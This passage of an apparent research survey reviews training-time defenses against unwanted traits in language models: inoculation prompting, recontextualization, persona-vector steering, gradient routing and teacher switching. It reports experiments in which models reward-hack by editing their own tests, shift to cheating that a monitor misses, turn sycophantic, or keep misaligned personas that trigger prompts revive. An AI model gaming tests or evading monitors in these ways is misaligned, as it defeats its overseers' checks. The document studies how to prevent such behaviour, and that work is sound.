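The extra solutions can come from people, from a second generator, or from a model that rewrites dense solutions in plain prose, which the developer then checks against the answer key again. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering vectors inside GRPO to vary what the model samples, which might also produce correct solutions without the trait. A second generator brings its own traits, however. When Xu and colleagues used correct solutions from a larger model, their student models' answers became much longer. After collecting the extra solutions, the developer trains the generator on the enlarged set and measures the slope again.

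Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied how many such examples a developer needs. They built six training sets in which most examples showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answers in French written entirely in capitals. Only 5% of the examples were clean, showing the wanted trait alone. The researchers repeated these until they filled 25% of the training positions, and gave them different prompts from the rest. The unwanted trait then appeared about as rarely as when 25% or 50% of the examples were clean and none were repeated. Part of the benefit came from repetition alone, since it also helped when all the examples had the same prompt.

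The clean examples have to be good answers as well as free of the trait. In the French experiment, when they were replaced with answers in neither French nor capitals, the trained model wrote about as little French as it had before training. In some of the experiments, training on only the small clean set for as long as on the full mixture produced many invalid responses.

Treating examples with the unwanted trait as clean made the trait much more common, whereas treating clean examples as unwanted had little effect. An operator should therefore use a detector that is strict about which examples it accepts as clean, even if it finds only a few.

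This defense fails when the trait itself produces the quality. Suppose dense notation is why 67% of dense solutions are correct but only 25% of plain ones are. Training on the balanced set may lower the generator's use of dense notation to 20%, but it doesn't improve the plain solutions the generator writes. The share of correct solutions falls from 40% to 33%, and 40% of the new correct solutions are dense. Selection therefore favors dense notation again, and after one more round of selection and training, 64% of the solutions the key accepts would be dense.

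The generator must then have another way to reach the same quality. Qwen2.5-Math-7B developed one during reinforcement learning, when its prose answers overtook its answers with code. Some traits have no substitute, such as attempting an answer. A model can't answer correctly if it abstains, so no set of examples can include correct answers from a model that does.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* requests the unwanted trait during training so that the model does not learn it as a default. The developer writes an instruction that brings out the trait, adds it to the training prompts, leaves the training answers unchanged, and removes the instruction at deployment.

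Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, with the answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained without an instruction used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

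A simplified calculation shows how this might limit enrichment. Let q be the share of training solutions that are dense, p the share the model writes under the training prompt, and z = log(p/(1 − p)) the corresponding log-odds. If the model can adjust only z, the average log-likelihood of the training data's mix is

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and its derivative with respect to z is q − p. Training on the accepted solutions under an ordinary prompt therefore starts with a push of 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24, which is the enrichment itself. If an instruction makes the model use dense notation 60% of the time, the push is zero. If it raises the share to 90%, the push is −0.30 and training makes the notation rarer. How much of this push reaches the model's behavior under ordinary prompts is a separate question, which only an experiment can answer.

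Most published tests use data in which nearly every example has the trait. This puts q close to 1, so the more an instruction brings out the trait, the smaller the push. The results broadly match this prediction. Across four comparisons by Wichers and colleagues, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited a trait before training and how well it inoculated against that trait ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. Instructions unrelated to the trait did much worse.

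This gives a simple way to choose an instruction, but it isn't fully reliable. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better against sycophancy than the same sentence with "respond" in place of "behave". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its instructions often failed to elicit any harmful behavior, perhaps because the original model refused. Using several instructions can also weaken the defense. In *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), a model's sycophancy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 94 without a defense, 41 with instructions drawn at random from three, and 6 on average with a single fixed instruction.

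With inoculation, the developer has to describe the trait but doesn't have to detect it in each example. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers expressing odd but harmless tastes in art and music, and the model still became somewhat misaligned. Calling the model "a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts substantially reduced the misalignment. So inoculation may work against traits that no reader would find in the training text.

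Inoculation's effect on quality varies. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss when they applied it to clean data, except that one model became worse at following instructions. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, inoculating against Spanish made GPT-4.1, but not Qwen, worse at learning to write in capital letters.

### How an inoculated trait comes back

Inoculation makes a trait depend on the prompt, and other prompts can bring it back. One dataset in *Conditional misalignment* taught GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when questions had a distinctive format. Without inoculation, it did so 31% of the time. After inoculation it almost never did, but repeating the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

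Similar failures occur with other versions of the method. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied inoculation at an earlier stage of training and marked the unsafe text with a special "quarantine" token. The finished model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt and 0.51 with a prompt mentioning quarantine. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revive a trait most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similar wording is a weaker predictor, so an auditor can't find every risky prompt by looking for paraphrases.

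Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to stop users from triggering the trait. They taught a frozen model a new token that stood for the trait, used the token as the inoculation prompt, and deleted it before deployment. They tested a Qwen model that had learned to give reckless advice about extreme sports. When a user typed the English inoculation prompt, 32% of the model's answers were misaligned after ordinary stratified inoculation (Dymkiewicz and colleagues' version with clean examples), compared with 0.1% after inoculation with the token. However, the trait was still in the model, and someone with access to the weights could search for prompts that revived much of it in a Gemma model and part of it in OLMo, though not in Qwen.

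Results in reinforcement learning are mixed, and all come from experiments in which the judge rewards cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) introduced a number puzzle in which a model can pass by changing its own test. With inoculation, two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never afterwards. In the programming benchmark by Wong and colleagues, inoculation gave only partial protection, with results that varied widely between runs. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also found the effect of inoculation partial and inconsistent, while the paper's own regularization method suppressed cheating and kept the gain in accuracy. Anthropic has still used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, as Africa and Holmes note.

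### Recontextualization

In *recontextualization*, the developer samples outputs under a prompt that discourages the trait, selects among them as usual, and trains on the selected outputs under a prompt that permits the trait. This lowers the trait's base rate in the samples and adds a form of inoculation during training.

In the earlier calculation, a discouraging prompt reduced dense notation to 23% of accepted solutions. The model uses the notation 36% of the time under the ordinary prompt, so training on those solutions under that prompt gives a push of 0.23 − 0.36 = −0.13. If training instead uses a permissive prompt that raises the model's use to 60%, the push becomes 0.23 − 0.60 = −0.37. In Azarbal's experiment with honest programs, the prompts changed in the opposite direction, and the model learned to hack.

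According to Tan and colleagues, the main study, by Azarbal and colleagues, shows that recontextualization can reduce specification gaming (exploiting a flawed reward) in reinforcement learning. Because the reward there is flawed, the result doesn't directly concern an accurate judge. The method needs only two prompts and no detector, but the discouraging prompt may lower quality. The method also trains the model on text it would have been less likely to write under the training prompt, which could make conditional misalignment worse. *Conditional misalignment* reports more such misalignment in two models when they were trained on text they were less likely to write, but nobody seems to have tested this for recontextualization.

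### Steering during training

*Preventative steering* adds the trait to the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. The developer collects responses with and without the trait and averages the model's activity over each set. The difference between the averages is a *persona vector*, a direction associated with the trait. The developer adds this vector at one layer throughout training and removes it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

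Grant and colleagues compared steering with inoculation by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly malicious answers written in capitals. They set both defenses to reduce how much capitalization the model learned by roughly the same amount, to about half of what it learned without them.

| Defense | "Evil" score (0–100) | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 31.5 | 54.8% |
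| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |

Stronger versions of either defense blocked nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals. A developer may therefore lose a harmless or useful trait that appears in the same examples as an unwanted one.

The two methods differ more when the model already has the trait, as it usually does after a pipeline has run for several rounds. When Grant and colleagues continued training an already malicious model on malicious data, steering lowered its trait score by 61 points compared with undefended training, while three-prompt inoculation lowered it by less than one point. The q − p calculation suggests that steering works better here because a strong vector can make the model show more of the trait than the training data does, so training pushes the trait down. Consistent with this, the researchers found that steering reversed the training signal along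 the trait's direction, while inoculation only brought it close to zero.

Steering can have side effects that ordinary capability tests miss. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested it on three models with training data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, the invention of facts. At the highest strength, scores on the MMLU knowledge test barely changed. Steering against hallucination left that trait at 70% or more, but the success rate of harmful requests in one safety test fell by 39 to 85 points. Steering against sycophancy reduced that trait to 28% in a Llama model but raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8% to 12%. In the larger Qwen model, it raised compliance with unsafe prompts on another test from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise.

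Neither study used a judge to select among outputs. Both trained on data that displayed the unwanted trait throughout, and a trait that selection makes only slightly more common might need a much smaller vector. The developer needs contrasting examples and access to the model's internal activity, but doesn't have to label the training outputs.

### Gradient routing and concept ablation

*Gradient routing* directs what a model learns from unwanted examples into parameters that the developer later deletes. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, introduced a version called GRAFT:

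1. Add two sets of new neurons to the model, one to keep and one to discard.
2. Have a monitor flag outputs with the trait. Flagged outputs update only the discard set, and the others update both.
3. Train the model at intervals with the discard set switched off, so that it learns to work without it.
4. Delete the discard set before deployment.

The researchers tested GRAFT on the number puzzle from *Countdown-Code*, with a monitor that detected only one way of cheating. Penalizing flagged answers made Qwen3-8B switch to a kind of cheating that the monitor did not detect, in about 26% of answers. With GRAFT, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero after the deletion, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Training the two sets without routing left cheating at about 22%. Inoculation and preventative steering reduced cheating but did not eliminate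 it, and the models trained with them solved fewer puzzles than the model trained with GRAFT.

GRAFT can thus work with a detector that misses much of the trait. The detector doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for evading it. In a test with Qwen3-32B, the researchers labeled only 20% of the training examples that contained cheating. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it never did, while the original model cheated about 30% of the time. The test used one training run per method and 99 tasks. Without the prompt, the cheating rate stayed below about 5% for nearly all the methods, so the tasks could not show which of them worked better.

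The defense can remove useful learning too. Examples without the trait update both sets, so some of the skill they teach may end up in the set that the developer deletes. In two of six small test environments, performance fell to almost nothing when the researchers skipped the third step. Africa and Holmes found that GRAFT removed unwanted traits more completely than inoculation did but kept less of the desired learning from the same data. In a programming test, 32% of Gemma's solutions were correct after GRAFT, compared with 67% after stratified inoculation.

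This drawback could be greater with an accurate judge. In the puzzle, the flagged answers were wrong, so the model had little to learn from them. In the running example, all the accepted solutions are correct, and 60% of them are dense. If the dense ones were routed into the discard set, the model would learn most of what it keeps from the 160 plain solutions.

*Concept ablation* removes the model's activity along a trait's direction during training, so that training can't use it. Someone has to identify the direction but doesn't have to label each output. Kitkana and Arora got an encouraging result in digit networks, where removing the part of each update that the two tasks shared stopped the hidden transfer. In language models, one direction may not capture the whole trait. When Grant and colleagues removed the training signal along the persona vector, steering protected the model less,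 but inoculation protected it as well as before. Both defenses must therefore work partly through other directions, and a trait could spread through those too.

### A teacher from another model family

A developer can also replace the teacher with a model from another family, have it answer the same prompts, select answers with the same judge, and train on those. Hidden traces pass mainly between models that share a base model, so the new teacher should transmit fewer of them. The developer doesn't need to know what the trait is, so this is one of the few options against traits that nobody has thought to look for.

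Switching to a different teacher model does nothing about traits in the readable text, and it can make an inoculated trait easier to revive. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt. Repeating that prompt later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers and 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had. Using a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. The student's quality also depends on the new teacher, so the developer should compare accuracy and unintended traits before switching.

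### Whether results from flawed judges carry over

The reinforcement-learning results for inoculation, recontextualization and gradient routing come from settings with flawed judges. In those settings, a model can earn reward by cheating instead of doing honest work, so suppressing cheating can improve the real results. An accurate judge accepts only good outputs, so suppressing a trait can only maintain or reduce quality, unless the change also helps the model learn.

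Some supervised experiments come closer to the case of an accurate judge. In the sycophancy test by Wichers and colleagues, users proposed solutions to problems about greatest common divisors, and the model learned to praise the user and confirm the answer. The users were always right during training, so an answer key would have accepted every example. Training still made the model more likely to agree with wrong solutions. Most inoculation prompts that instructed the model to treat the user's solution as correct reduced this tendency, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem.

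The researchers' restaurant reviews also had true labels. Among reviews that mentioned ambiance, the researchers kept only the positive ones, and among the rest they kept only the negative ones. This taught a Llama model to use ambiance as a shortcut. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. The trait spread because of which accurately labeled examples the researchers kept, much as it would in a pipeline.

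Africa and Holmes repeated the sycophancy test on larger models, with less success. The table gives the share of wrong user solutions that each model confirmed.

| Defense | Qwen3.6-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 14.9% |
| Stratified inoculation | 17.7% | 14.7% |
| Inoculation with a deleted token | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Gradient routing | 26.2% (unreliable) | 14.2% |

The gradient-routing result for Qwen is unreliable because some runs diverged, produced incoherent replies or failed a validity check. Only stratified inoculation clearly helped, and only on Qwen. The same methods had cut reward hacking sharply, so a method's success against a trait that a flawed judge rewards does not reliably predict its success against one that merely accompanies correct answers.

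The stronger results would carry over only if the instruction, vector or monitor could isolate the trait from the quality that comes with it, and if the generator could produce equally good outputs without the trait. An operator can test both conditions by training two models on the selected outputs, one with the defense and one without, then comparing their accuracy and how much they show the trait under ordinary prompts and under prompts that resemble the training ones.

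### Comparing the defenses

In the table, "name" means that someone has to describe the trait in advance, and "label" means that someone has to detect it in individual examples.

| Defense | What it changes | Need for detection | Cost in quality | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining data | Base rate | Label, across the whole corpus | Unclear; needs a new model | Moderate for answer formats in small models |
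| Prior alignment training | Base rate | Name | Usually small | Good on standard prompts; the trait can survive behind cues |
| Discouraging sampling prompt | Base rate | Name | Small unless the trait helps produce quality | Weak |
| Good outputs without the trait | Slope | Label, at least for a small clean set | High if the trait produces the quality | Moderate; six supervised experiments |
| Inoculation prompting | Transmission | Name | Small to moderate | Strong in supervised training, mixed in reinforcement learning; other prompts can revive the trait |
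| Recontextualization | Base rate and transmission | Name | Depends on the sampling prompt | Limited, with a flawed judge |
| Preventative steering | Transmission | Name, with contrasting examples | Can block useful traits and change refusals | Moderate; little testing with selected outputs |
| Gradient routing | Transmission | Label, but the detector can miss many cases | Moderate, perhaps high with an accurate judge | Strong on one puzzle with a flawed judge, weak on sycophancy |
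| Concept ablation | Transmission | Name, with a known direction | Unclear | Weak |
| Teacher from another family | Transmission of hidden traces | None | Depends on the teacher | Moderate; exceptions exist |
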